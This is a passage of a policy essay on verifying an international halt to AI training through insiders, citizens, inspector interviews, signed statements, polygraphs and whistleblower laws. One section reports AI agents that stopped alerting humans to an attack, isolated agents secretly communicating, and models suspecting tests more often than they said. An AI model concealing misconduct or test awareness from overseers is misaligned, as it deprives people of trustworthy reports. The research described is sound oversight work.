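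Compartmentation also reduces the number of people who understand what they see. Perhaps 300 people work at the cluster, but only ten know that it is running a forbidden training run. The other 290 think they are serving customers or repairing a fault. If each person who knows independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting the run within a year, the chance of at least one report falls from 95 percent with 300 people to about 10 percent with ten. Some of the 290 may become suspicious, but an employee who only suspects a breach has less to report and more reason to wait.

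A rival can also lower N and r together. If it cuts a project from 300 people to 30, it will keep the most loyal and remove anyone who has complained, so the people who remain are probably less likely to talk than those who left.

The rate at which insiders report also changes over time. Before reporting a breach, most people check what they saw, talk to a partner or a lawyer, and perhaps complain internally. If everyone took at least two months to do this, no report would arrive in the first two months, however many people knew. The rate might then jump after a round of dismissals, an accident or a first report that encourages others. It might also drop if the company punished someone as a warning to the rest.

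*Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes a related idea from the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" when its members lose little and gain much by defecting. Snowden faced severe punishment but evidently thought that revealing the surveillance was worth it. A government can make defecting more attractive by offering rewards, asylum and protection from dismissal, so r depends partly on policy. The rival can also change r by threatening prison or persuading staff that the other side is cheating.

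The formula is still useful for comparing situations. It is least reliable when it gives a very high chance of a report, because a shared fear or a well-kept cover story can silence hundreds of people at once.

### What happens when AI does the work

Automation could reduce the number of witnesses much further. If 300 employees each have a 0.1 percent chance of speaking within a year, the chance of at least one report is 26 percent. If whistleblower laws made each employee ten times as likely to speak, but automation cut the staff to 30, that chance would stay the same. If the laws had no effect, the same cut in staff would reduce it to 3 percent.

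Scher explains why this matters most for secret projects. A rival now needs both computing power and rare human experts to advance the most capable models, but it will need only the computing power once AI systems can do the research themselves. Perhaps only a handful of managers would then know what the machines were doing.

Even so, Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects. Most other methods work only at sites the verifier already knows about, so whistleblowers could be the best method available and still miss most small, automated projects.

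### Would an AI system report a breach?

If AI systems replace the engineers, they might also report violations in their place, provided developers were required to train them to do so, as Baker and colleagues suggested. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues more generally that societies should protect, and perhaps require, whistleblowing by AI agents, but only within a system that checks reports and guards against false ones and manipulation.

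In experiments, current AI models sometimes report wrongdoing. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that puts an AI model into simulated situations and has other models score its behaviour. The company tried it on 14 leading models with 111 sets of instructions. According to The Decoder, in some of the tests models acted as agents inside fictional organisations and came across signs of misconduct. Whether they reported it depended heavily on how much freedom they had and how far the organisation's leaders were involved.

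Some models also raised false alarms, trying to report conduct that the instructions explicitly described as harmless. The published summaries give no overall error rate, but even a low rate could overwhelm a verifier. If 10,000 AI agents worked at a company and each raised a false alarm once in a thousand days, the verifier would receive ten false alarms a day. Human tips are already hard to sort. The SEC received about 24,980 in its 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 whistleblowers, although many of the tips that received no award may have been honest or even correct.

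The opposite error, silence, may be worse. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a mid-sized model to work in teams of up to nine agents. They rewarded each team for its shared results and gave no reward for reporting problems to outsiders. At ten points during training, they tested the agents in three simulated situations, with 30 runs of each.

In the first, the agents could take control away from a human committee, but none did. After 50 training steps, at least one agent in every run also raised a concern with an independent inspector. From step 100 onwards, that happened in at most 7 percent of runs.

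In the second, a company wanted its engineers to sign a false safety report about a product that could catch fire. At least 99 percent of the agents refused at every stage. The share that also told the regulator fell from 68 percent to a low of 36 percent, climbed back to 68 percent and ended at 53 percent.

In the third test, based on the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, other agents pressed the model to join a cyberattack. It again refused, but reports to the human evaluation team fell from 77 percent of runs at training step 50 to none by step 186. For most of training, agents in nearly every run still considered telling the humans but did not do so.

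Zarov and colleagues suspect that the agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded it, but their experiments don't prove this. The model they tested was also much less capable than the best models, and agents may behave differently outside a simulation. However, they note that none of the agents involved in the real break-in alerted a human. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another in that incident.

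That silence also shows why a verifier can't treat 1,200 agents as 1,200 potential whistleblowers. Copies of one model had the same training, so if one stays silent in a given situation, the others probably will too, and a thousand copies may count for little more than one in the formula.

A cheating rival would also try to stop its AI systems from reporting it. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) urges intelligence agencies to treat an AI system with trusted access much as they treat an employee who might be a spy, by tracking what it can reach and rechecking it regularly. A company that wanted to hide a training run could use the same precautions to find and remove any tendency to report. It could also cut the system off from the internet. Since October 2026 OpenAI has trained its most advanced models without internet access, for good safety reasons, and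 such a model can't contact an outside inspector unless someone builds a channel for it.

One advantage of AI systems over human witnesses is that a verifier can test them in advance. With the rival's consent, inspectors could take a copy of its automated engineer, stage hundreds of fake breaches and count how many it reported and how many false alarms it raised. They would have to allow for the chance that the model recognised the test. Graves describes research by Anthropic suggesting that its models suspected they were being tested more often than they said so. The inspectors would also need to know that the rival was using the same model in its real work, which again raises the problem of checking what runs on its chips.

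## What can ordinary citizens notice and report?

A company can limit what its engineers know and watch them for signs of disloyalty. It has much less control over its customers, neighbours and the firms it hires. These outsiders far outnumber the staff, though each sees less. Since the 1940s, scientists and lawyers have proposed enlisting whole populations to check compliance with disarmament treaties. They were thinking of nuclear weapons, but some of their reasoning also applies to a halt in AI.

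### Inspection by the people

Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian (2023), in *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, trace the idea of societal verification to a 1946 essay by the physicist Leo Szilard. Lewis Bohn took it up at RAND in 1956 and later wrote about "non-physical" inspection. Bansak (2012) explains that in non-physical inspection, inspectors look for people who know about a violation, rather than for things such as factories, chemicals and tremors, as they ordinarily would.

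Seymour Melman, who taught industrial engineering at Columbia University, called his version of citizen reporting "inspection by the people". In *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), he estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years to build. A government building them secretly would therefore need thousands of accomplices, any of whom could expose it. Building a leading AI model may take only a few hundred people, so this argument is weaker for AI.

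Melman wanted treaties to require citizens to report violations to an international inspectorate. The inspectorate would use broadcasts and newspapers to explain what to look for, and would protect anyone who came forward, if necessary by helping them move abroad. It would also constantly post test letters to itself from all over the country. If letters disappeared or arrived opened, the inspectors would know someone was interfering with the mail. Melman thought people would report violations if they saw the treaty as humanity's protection against extermination.

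To find out whether they would, the sociologist William Evan arranged a poll in six countries in March 1958.

| Country | Favoured a duty to report secret weapons work | Said they would report it themselves |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 73% | 80% |
| Great Britain | 54% | 50% |
| France | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 86% | 73% |
| India | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 80% | 83% |

Melman accepted that people might not do what they told a pollster, but argued that even half as many people would be a powerful force. The poll probably overstated people's willingness to report, because its question was about "someone" making forbidden weapons, and it is easier to imagine reporting an unspecified person than one's own employer or government.

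Others relied more on law and money. *Societal Verification* (Rotblat, 1993) describes three of their plans. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, who proposed a much stronger United Nations, would have required anyone who knew of a violation to report it immediately. The UN would have offered informants rewards, as well as asylum for them and their families, and no country would have been allowed to punish them. Bohn wanted every government to make it a crime to hide a violation from inspectors, and to publicise that law. Szilard suggested in 1961 that the accused government should pay the informant a tax-free million dollars, and get the money back if the information proved false.

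Interest in citizen reporting faded later in the 1960s as the Cold War intensified and satellites offered another way to check. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, revived the idea in 1992 and named it societal verification. He argued that catching 90 to 95 percent of violations might be enough for ordinary weapons, but not for a ban on nuclear ones, because a state with a few hidden bombs could blackmail the others. He thought citizens could help catch the remaining violations. His proposed treaty clause would have each country make reporting a legal right and duty, so that telling foreign inspectors about a secret bomb would no longer be treason.

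Rotblat expected the law to remove the stigma of informing, but he thought the motive should be moral. People would report because they feared nuclear war and felt a "loyalty to mankind". He was wary of rewards because they might encourage false reports. He had most hope for scientists and engineers. In the 1958 poll, 84 percent of them said they would report a violation, compared with 69 percent of everyone else. Their professional organisations could also keep a register of experts and notice who changed jobs or stopped publishing.

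Governments have been less keen. When states negotiated a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, campaigners proposed a "Rotblat clause", but the states did not agree to it.

### The editor who exposed a secret air force

Germany between the world wars shows what could happen to people who reported violations when no such clause existed. The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having an air force. In March 1929, Die Weltbühne, a Berlin magazine edited by Carl von Ossietzky, published an article by Walter Kreiser that accused the army of secretly building one and working with the Soviet Red Army. In November 1931, after a closed trial, Germany's supreme court sentenced Kreiser and Ossietzky to 18 months in prison each.

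Kreiser fled, while Ossietzky chose to stay and serve his sentence. According to *The Good Traitor* (McQueen, 2024), his supporters collected 42,036 signatures asking for a shorter sentence. The petition failed, but a general amnesty freed him in December 1932 after seven months. The Nazis arrested him again the following February and sent him to a concentration camp, where guards beat him. He later won the Nobel Peace Prize.

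The treaty did not protect people like Ossietzky, as the court had explained in a 1923 case against another journalist, Walter Oehme. It held that Versailles bound states and not individuals, and that "every citizen must remain loyal to his own country". Rotblat's clause was meant to prevent such rulings by writing the right to report into each country's own law. Such a clause might have given Ossietzky a defence in 1931, but it would hardly have helped him in 1933, when the Nazis detained their critics without trial.

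The German cases also cast doubt on Melman's belief that a single leak could ruin a secret weapons programme. In *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism*, Tscheu (2026) finds that journalists repeatedly exposed illegal rearmament. The supreme court convicted only eleven of them, and the Foreign Office quietly had many other cases dropped. Rearmament continued because most German parties accepted it, while the Allied governments already knew about most of it and tolerated some. The Foreign Office worried more that such articles would turn the foreign public against Germany. Citizens' reports can therefore create political pressure even when they give a foreign government little new information, but they can't make it act.

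A prosecution may also draw attention to the secret. The court did not publish its judgment against Ossietzky and Kreiser, but Press Association's *State Secrets*, a telegram sent from Berlin the day after the verdict, reported much speculation about the case because Germany was not allowed an air force. If a rival that claims to have halted training prosecutes someone for revealing a training run, a verifier should take an interest but should not treat the prosecution as proof that the run took place. The German court convicted Oehme even though it considered his reports untrue, and in 1928 it convicted two more journalists over articles it found false.

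Legal protection came late. *Aus der Chronik des Nobelpreises für Carl von Ossietzky* (1969) quotes a West German government bulletin as saying that the Ossietzky case could not happen again after a 1968 change to the treason law. Even so, the country's highest criminal court refused to overturn his conviction at the end of a review that began in 1988, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *German court in 1992 upheld 1931 treason conviction of Carl von Ossietzky* (2015).

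### Asking less of the public

The internet revived interest in citizens' reports, and newer proposals ask people to take fewer risks. In *From the Manhattan Project to the Cloud*, Gottemoeller (2011), then a senior American arms-control official, suggested a "public verification challenge" in which a government would invite the public to check that it was not hiding missiles in the woods. Citizens might also help to confirm that a nuclear facility had closed, and a verifier would want similar help from them in an AI halt.

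The model was a 2009 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It put up ten red weather balloons around the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. About two million people took part. The winning team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took 8 hours and 52 minutes. It rewarded people for recruiting others as well as for finding balloons, and signed up nearly 5,400 helpers in about 36 hours.

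A search that fast could catch even a training run that lasts four and a half days, but hidden data centres would be harder to find than the balloons. The balloons were bright red and easy to recognise, and everyone knew there were ten. A hidden data centre can look like a warehouse, and the public would not know how many to look for. Gottemoeller also warned that a government might rig its own challenge, and that citizens of some countries would not be free to take part.

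The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, proposed an approach that puts even less of a burden on citizens. Its *Innovating Verification* (2014) redefined societal verification as governments and international bodies using information that individuals and experts already share. It explicitly rejected asking citizens to become "whistleblowers or amateur spies". In its example, a blogger posts a satellite picture of an unexplained building, and engineers, regional specialists and people who speak the local language work out what it might be. Governments then compare the answer with their own intelligence. This approach largely avoids the question of what would motivate citizens to betray a secret, because nobody has to do so.

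This is safer than Rotblat's plan but less ambitious, since he wanted citizens to hold their own governments to account. Al-Sayed and colleagues point out that most of today's independent analysts are in the United States and Western Europe and tend to study countries their governments already distrust. If the United States and China both halted training, China might reasonably doubt that these analysts would examine American data centres as closely as Chinese ones.

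### What the public could see of an AI halt

Baker and colleagues treat public information as a less robust supplement to their six layers of verification. This seems right, because the public sees much more of an AI company's service than of its research.

When a public service stops, users' complaints spread quickly. Gottemoeller described a researcher whose software tracked sudden jumps in the use of certain words on Twitter during the Libyan uprising of 2011 and predicted the fall of Tripoli to within a few hours. Similar software could easily detect a wave of complaints about an AI service. Business customers could report whether the company had also cut off paid access and stopped signing contracts.

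But a verifier needs observations that would distinguish a complete halt from one that affects only the public. The comparisons below are inferences from how AI companies work.

| Who | What they could observe | If everything has stopped | If only the public service has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and business customers | Whether they can reach the model | They can't | They can't |
| People living near a data centre | Cooling noise and traffic over several weeks | Both fall sharply | Both fall less, or soon recover |
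| Freelancers who write or grade training examples | The supply of new work | It dries up | It continues |
| Academics | What the company's researchers are doing | Some publish old work or look for jobs | Most stay busy and say little |
| Users, once service returns | The company's next model | It is little better than the last | It is much better |

None of these signs is conclusive. Freelancers may lose work because a company has switched suppliers or started using AI to grade its examples. Many AI researchers already publish little, so their silence is weaker evidence than a nuclear physicist's silence would have been to Rotblat. A surprisingly good new model is a stronger clue, but it comes out after the halt is over.

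Residents' reports of noise are most useful when the public AI service is off, because a site that exists to run AI should then make little noise. If a company halts only training, as OpenAI did in September 2026 while ChatGPT kept running, residents can tell almost nothing from the noise. A rival could also put undeclared chips beside a factory that was already noisy. Melman described a secret arms workshop hidden inside a leather tannery that smelled so bad inspectors never wanted to go in.

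While the service continues, users could also watch for a model that can suddenly discuss last week's news without searching the web. The company may have trained it since the halt began, or may only have added the news to the model's written instructions. Outside researchers would need to test the model carefully to tell which.

Public records could help find sites the rival has not declared. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post that its author calls "very raw", suggests combining company registers, building permits, equipment imports, job advertisements, and electricity and water data. These sources would be better at revealing a new data centre than a restart at an old one, because a restart needs no permit and may need no new staff.

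A rival that really plans to stop could make checking easier for the public. It could publish a list of its data centres before the shutdown and invite residents to compare recordings of the noise at each fence from before and after. This would make a false claim about the listed sites harder to sustain, though it would not rule out a secret one.

### Censors, hoaxes and too many tips

Citizens would probably report least in the countries where a verifier might need their reports most. Melman thought inspectors in the Soviet Union would have to work almost entirely without them. Rotblat was more hopeful. He argued that a dictatorship that refused to sign the treaty would arouse suspicion, and one that signed would have to accept monitoring offices that citizens could contact. A few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation, even if most people stayed silent. However, his argument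 assumes a treaty and monitoring offices in the country, and a unilateral halt would provide neither.

Governments can also block the channels. Hinderstein and Hartigan (2012), in *Societal Verification*, cite Egypt's attempts to shut down the internet during the 2011 protests, and a Chinese microblogging site that took points from users who spread information it deemed untrue. In a modern version of Melman's test letters, a verifier could post harmless messages from inside the country and see which ones disappeared. This would reveal censorship, but not what the missing reports contained.

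One suggestion for developing countries is to build reporting around business rather than politics. Ibrahim (2013), replying in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought this argument might be correct for arms control. A customer in a closed country can probably complain about a broken AI service more safely than they can write to foreign inspectors. But such complaints show only that the public AI service is off.

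People may also put themselves in danger without knowing it. In 2011 a man in Abbottabad, Pakistan, tweeted about the American raid on Osama bin Laden without realising what it was. Hinderstein and Hartigan ask what protection someone like him should have. NTI's approach doesn't involve asking residents to take risks, but if one posted a video of roaring fans at a supposedly idle data centre and foreign officials quoted it, a government could still punish them.

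Rotblat feared that a government planning to cheat might flood the system with false reports to discredit it. He suggested ignoring anonymous reports, checking who the others came from and punishing deliberate lies. These rules would keep out many hoaxes, but they would also keep out people who feared being punished, as Ossietzky was, if they gave their names. Rules against anonymity are also less useful now that AI can fabricate a convincing identity as easily as a convincing photograph.

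The Defense Science Board's *Assessment of Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Technologies* (2014) warned the Pentagon that greater openness may encourage better deception. If a rival knows that residents are listening to its cooling fans, it can move the work out of earshot. Al-Sayed and colleagues add that sorting so much public information requires software, and an adversary can plant misleading examples in the data that software learns from.

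Honest mistakes could cause as much trouble as hoaxes. Suppose two million people, as many as took part in the balloon contest, joined a search for secret training runs, and one in a thousand sent in a mistaken tip. The verifier would have 2,000 false leads to check. If each took two hours, ten analysts working eight-hour days would need 50 working days, which is far too slow.

Grouping the tips by place would save most of the work of checking them. Two thousand complaints about 40 data centres would leave only 40 sites to check, and investigators could use satellites or inspections to check first the sites that several unconnected people had named. The rival could exploit this too, by arranging dozens of complaints about an innocent site far from the one it was hiding.

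## How could staff talk safely to foreign inspectors?

One engineer who runs a training cluster could tell a verifier more about a halt than thousands of tips from the public. But she is also much easier to watch, because her employer chooses her computer and controls the rooms she works in, and the state may see whatever her employer sees. She needs a way to report that training has continued without either of them noticing.

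### Why an encrypted message may not be enough

Tools for private communication mostly protect a message while it travels. Encryption stops outsiders from reading it, and Tor, a network that passes traffic through several computers, makes it hard to tell who is contacting whom. Baker and colleagues point out that these tools weren't designed for people who may be under video surveillance or whose computers may contain a back door. A camera behind an engineer can film her screen, and spyware can copy her words before the computer encrypts them, so the state can read her message without breaking the encryption. The state might also block or alter the message, so she can't be sure that the verifier received what she wrote.

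Such tools may still suit people whom nobody watches closely. That matters for large suppliers such as the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business, which each have around 100,000 employees, too many for inspectors to meet. For staff at the centre of an AI programme, Baker and colleagues propose regular meetings in person.

### A building the rival doesn't control

Their plan starts with a building that the verifier physically secures, perhaps a small office near the rival's own. The agreement would oblige the rival to send relevant employees there for occasional brief visits. An engineer taking her turn would not attract the suspicion she would if she went alone and at her own request. Every visit should also be the same length. If most people left after 20 minutes and she stayed for an hour, her employer could guess why.

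UN weapons inspectors had a base of this kind at the Canal Hotel in Baghdad. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNMOVIC (the UN commission that replaced UNSCOM), describes how technicians wired the building to the inspectors' specifications to reduce the risk of eavesdropping. The inspectors encrypted some of their traffic to New York but did not consider it fully secure, and they sent the most sensitive material by messenger. They mainly wanted to stop Iraq from listening, and accepted that countries with the best codebreakers might still be able to. A verifier checking an AI halt could be dealing with one of those countries, so it would need better protection than the inspectors had.

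Regular visits are safe partly because employees can't choose when to go, but this also makes them slow. If 300 employees each visit for 20 minutes once every four weeks, there are 15 visits per working day, which one room can handle in five hours. An engineer who discovers a secret training run would wait two weeks on average for her next visit. Weekly visits would need four rooms. With weekly visits, an engineer who learned of a 4.5-day training run on its first day would have about a 64 percent chance of a visit before it finished. With three willing witnesses on independent schedules, the chance that at least one would visit in time rises to about 95 percent.

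Scher suggests placing full-time auditors inside AI companies, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Staff could talk to an on-site auditor any day, but the company's cameras could record who did.

The rival could leave out everyone who works on a secret project, or send actors in their place. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier check the visitors against publication records and social media, ask them about things their job should have taught them, and check whether the rival has named a normal number of people for each role. An impostor could also report the deception. When inspectors in Iraq asked for the names of everyone who had worked on certain weapons programmes, the government omitted people it had named in its own earlier declarations.

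### Letting staff check the rival's story

If the rival declares that a cluster has been idle since Monday, an engineer who repaired it on Wednesday while it was running a job can see that the declaration is false. But the rival may not want to show the verifier its full declaration, which could contain training code or reveal how it divides its computing among projects.

Baker and colleagues suggest a fairly simple solution. The rival loads the declaration onto a personal computer, and the employee reads the parts that concern her own work. One representative of the rival and one of the verifier supervise from where neither can see the screen or keyboard. The verifier knows that she has read the declaration, but learns none of its secrets. The rival's representative can't see which entries she spends time on, which makes it harder to intimidate her. The verifier may also copy a cryptographic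 hash, a short fingerprint of the files, to check that the rival has made the same claims elsewhere.

She can then tell the verifier in private whether anything was wrong. Both sides would agree beforehand on what she may disclose and what the verifier may ask. Baker and colleagues would let her describe a possible violation in general terms and say what would help to investigate it, but not hand over models, data or code. If an inspector pressed her for trade secrets, she could tell her employer.

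This last safeguard creates a risk, because an employer that may ask its staff whether the inspectors behaved properly can also ask what they told the inspectors. An agreement could limit these conversations to complaints that employees choose to make, although a determined state would ignore the limit. The details of a report may also identify the employee who made it if only a few people knew them.

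Clear instructions from leaders might help some employees to speak. Scher cites a 1973 order in which the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. World leaders could declare that secret AI work is a serious offence even if a superior orders it. An engineer whose leader was secretly cheating would have good reason to doubt this declaration, but she could at least quote it in her defence.

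### Questions for a halt

Baker and colleagues designed their channel for AI rules in general. For a halt to training, it could work like this:

1. Before the shutdown, the rival declares its clusters, the training jobs it will stop, the time at which it will stop them, and the services that will continue.
2. It names the people who operate each cluster, and the verifier checks their identities.
3. Each person visits once before the shutdown, so that the verifier learns what normal work looks like, and then every week.
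4. On each visit, the engineer reads the entries for her own clusters and answers a fixed set of questions in private.
5. If an answer contradicts the declaration, the verifier asks only for the place, the date, the job's label and the kind of record that could confirm it. The visit still ends on time.

An operations engineer could answer the following questions with "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

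| Question | What an unexpected answer might reveal |
|---|---|
| Does the declaration include every cluster you work on? | An undeclared site |
| Did all training on your clusters stop by the declared time? | A job that the order missed |
| Has any training started since, under any name? | A secret restart |
| Do any jobs seem to be doing something other than their labels suggest? | Training disguised as customer service |
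| Has anyone asked you to change job records or turn off logging? | An attempt to mislead the verifier |
| Have any of your colleagues moved to work they can't discuss? | A separate secret project |
| Has anyone told you how to answer these questions? | Coaching |

She can answer all of these questions without describing a model, revealing a training method or saying how many chips a job uses. Some unexpected answers will have innocent explanations. For example, an engineer might have run a short training job to test repaired chips, or a colleague might have moved to a confidential product. So the verifier should use the answers to decide what to check next.

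Other kinds of halt need different questions. If the rival has promised to stop using a model internally, the verifier could ask researchers whether they or anyone on their team can still run it at work. If the rival has promised only to reduce capacity, the engineer could say whether the declared number of active machines looks right from what she sees, without revealing the number. A company that halts voluntarily could invite a trusted outside body to run the visits.

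### What people reveal by accident

Interviews can also catch people who mean to keep quiet. An inspector could ask five engineers separately what they did on the morning after training supposedly stopped. If it did stop, one may remember being bored and another being sent to work on a different system. If it continued, they would have to invent that morning and keep their stories consistent under questions they hadn't rehearsed. Honest people also forget things and contradict one another, so a few discrepancies prove little and might be less suspicious than five identical answers.

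Interviews and voluntary reports work well together, because a whistleblower doesn't stand out by talking to inspectors when everyone must be interviewed. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to the same narrow, agreed topics to protect trade secrets.

States have already accepted interviews in some agreements. According to Scher, the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly give inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. For AI researchers, Scher suggests that their own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* instead recommends neutral settings and guarantees of safety, and estimates that states could arrange interviews in less than a year. The second approach seems better for uncovering a violation, because an engineer may fear an official from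 her own government more than anyone else. A neutral observer could protect her from improper questions without reporting her answers to that government.

### Fifty-four requests in Iraq

When UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, they had unusually strong rights to interview anyone they chose, inside or outside the country, with or without Iraqi officials present (UNMOVIC, *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman*, 2003). But the Security Council could not make Iraqi scientists feel safe.

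At first, nobody the inspectors asked in Iraq would talk to them alone. According to a joint statement by UNMOVIC and the IAEA, published by the IAEA (2003), nuclear inspectors flew to a facility in northern Iraq on 25 January 2003 for a private interview, but the person declined to speak privately, so they held the interview with an Iraqi official in the room. Two days later, another person arrived at a Baghdad hotel with an official and insisted on having a witness. By 28 January, 16 requests had led to no private interviews, according to a second statement published by the IAEA (2003).

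Iraq had promised on 20 January to "encourage" people to accept private interviews. UNMOVIC held its first three on 6 and 7 February, shortly before the chief inspector, Hans Blix, was due to report to the Security Council. Reuters reported that the next people UNMOVIC approached again set conditions. Blix told the Council, in remarks broadcast by PBS, that some wanted an official present and others wanted to record the conversation. The inspectors refused recordings because they believed that tape recorders, like government minders, inhibited the scientists. In March, another statement on the IAEA website described a chemical researcher who insisted on taping the interview. This was the fifth private interview since 28 February to fail because of such a condition, though nine had gone ahead.

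Minders were common at site inspections. Blix said in his speech of 14 February, reproduced by Al-Bab, that there had sometimes been as many as five for every inspector. By 7 March, Iraq seemed to be encouraging scientists to give interviews without minders or tapes. Blix reported that day that 10 of the 38 people approached had accepted UNMOVIC's terms, seven of them in the previous week, according to Al-Bab's text of the speech. He still thought it hard to rule out pressure inside Iraq and planned to request interviews abroad "shortly", PBS reported. The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March.

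The inspectors' 54 requests led to 14 private interviews in total, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Iraq had also supplied lists of people who had handled or destroyed banned weapons, but the inspectors had to leave before they could interview some of those who had destroyed anthrax. In his last briefing to the Council, summarised in the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003), Blix said that they had spoken to only a handful of the people involved in the 1991 destruction, and that Iraq's totalitarian government cast doubt on all interviews.

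Iraq had largely given up its banned weapons by then, so most of the people who refused private interviews were probably not protecting a hidden stockpile. A scientist who brought a witness or a tape recorder could prove afterwards that he had said nothing disloyal. A verifier checking an AI halt should be careful about treating a refusal as a sign of guilt.

The interviews in Iraq also lacked most of the protections that Baker and colleagues propose. The inspectors chose particular people, who had to agree publicly to see them alone. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews* describes sessions lasting two and a half to four hours. Anyone who accepted was conspicuous. Short, compulsory visits for a whole workforce would remove the need to volunteer, but the staff would still have to go home to a country whose government might punish them.

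### Signed statements

Scher suggests that AI organisations regularly submit statements, signed by at least five independent employees from different divisions, confirming that no forbidden research is under way or planned. The idea resembles the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts personally and sets criminal penalties for false statements.

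When staff confirm a halt, each person should sign a statement covering only what they can see. For example, an engineer might confirm that all training on two named clusters stopped at six o'clock and has not resumed.

Who chooses the signatories also matters. Suppose 30 of a company's 300 technical staff know about a secret training run. If the verifier picks five people at random, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of them knows. If it picks 30, the chance rises to about 96 percent. Anyone picked who knows about the run must then lie, refuse to sign or report it. If the company picks the signatories, it can choose people who know nothing and will sign in good faith.

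Scher thinks signed statements from employees take little effort to collect but are ineffective against a highly competent adversary. They would probably work better against a company that broke its promise without its government's knowledge, because employees could go to prison for lying. A government that ordered the violation would have no reason to prosecute them. Employees could at least sign in the verifier's building, where they could refuse without their managers watching.

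### Would a lie detector help?

A polygraph records bodily responses, such as heart rate and sweating, while someone answers questions. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the psychologist David Lykken argued that no set of these responses is unique to deception. An honest but nervous engineer could therefore appear to be lying.

How well a polygraph works depends on what the examiner asks. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2021), a report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, found that polygraphs can detect lies about a specific incident "at rates well above chance". The report did not find them useful for screening, in which examiners question many people without a particular incident in mind. Scher, citing a 2003 review by the US National Research Council, likewise notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are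 reliable for screening. Even so, the CIA and the National Security Agency require them for all personnel, and MIT Technology Review put the number of polygraph screenings at more than 2.5 million a year.

Screening every AI researcher by asking about secret training would have the same problem with false results as testing volunteer spies. Suppose a verifier tests 5,000 researchers, ten of whom are lying about a secret run, with a test that is right 90 percent of the time for both liars and honest people. It would flag nine liars and 499 honest people. If the rival had stopped and all 5,000 were telling the truth, the test would still flag 500 of them.

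Polygraphs might be more useful once the verifier has a lead. If the verifier learned the code name of a secret training run, an examiner could read a suspected engineer six names, only one of them real. Someone who had never heard of the run would have no reason to react more strongly to the real name. This is a test for what Lykken called "guilty knowledge", and it works only if the verifier has a detail that innocent people don't know. A single strong reaction could be chance, so the verifier would want to test several details.

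Newer methods have not solved the screening problem. JASON found that none of the alternatives it examined, including radar, thermal cameras and eye tracking, was mature, and most were unproven. It was especially scornful of voice stress analysis, which looks for signs of lying in someone's speech, and joked that a cardboard box covered in foil would be cheaper and might still frighten people into telling the truth.

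Scher thinks that even an unreliable lie-detector test could be useful for deciding what to investigate next, and suggests that governments sponsor better tests, which they could use on officials as well as researchers. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of research ideas from a group that writes scenarios about AI, also favours faster development of lie detectors. It recommends that the work be open so that no single government or company can capture the technology.

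Baker and colleagues agree that reliable lie detectors could make interviews much stronger, but decline to recommend developing them because they could be abused. Some governments already seem interested in such uses. *Loyalty Tests* (Cooperman, 2022) describes a Chinese science centre's post about AI that would combine facial expressions, brain signals and skin readings to measure how well people had absorbed political education. The centre later deleted the post.

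Developing a reliable lie detector openly would not stop a government from using it on its own citizens. The government could ask everyone on a secret AI project each morning whether they planned to tell the inspectors anything, then remove the likely whistleblowers before their next visit to the verifier's building.

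## Which laws and rewards would bring insiders forward?

An engineer may be able to tell foreign inspectors privately that her company is still training models after promising to stop. But if her employer or government later finds out it was her, she could lose her career or go to prison. Laws can reduce that risk, and rewards can help compensate for it. Legislators have recently begun to protect people who report problems at AI companies, though they did not have foreign inspectors in mind.

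### What the new AI laws cover

| Law or bill | Status | Who can use it | What they may report | To whom | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees who handle the risk of serious AI incidents | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Any member of the public, but without special protection | Critical safety incidents | A state office | None |
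| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | The same kind of employees as in California | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law | State emergency agency, attorney general, federal authorities, managers | None |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | In force | Staff, former staff, contractors, suppliers and others | Breaches of the AI Act | Employers, national and EU authorities, sometimes the public | None required |
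| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, serious dangers, weak security | Regulators, police, Congress, managers | None |
| US Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Proposed | People who know about illegal exports | Chip smuggling | Commerce Department | 10–30% of fines |

California's law could already cover some broken promises to stop training. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. According to the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), it bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a company announced that it had stopped training because a model was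 dangerous, but secretly continued, the announcement would arguably break the law. The rule might not apply if the company had promised to stop for diplomatic reasons.

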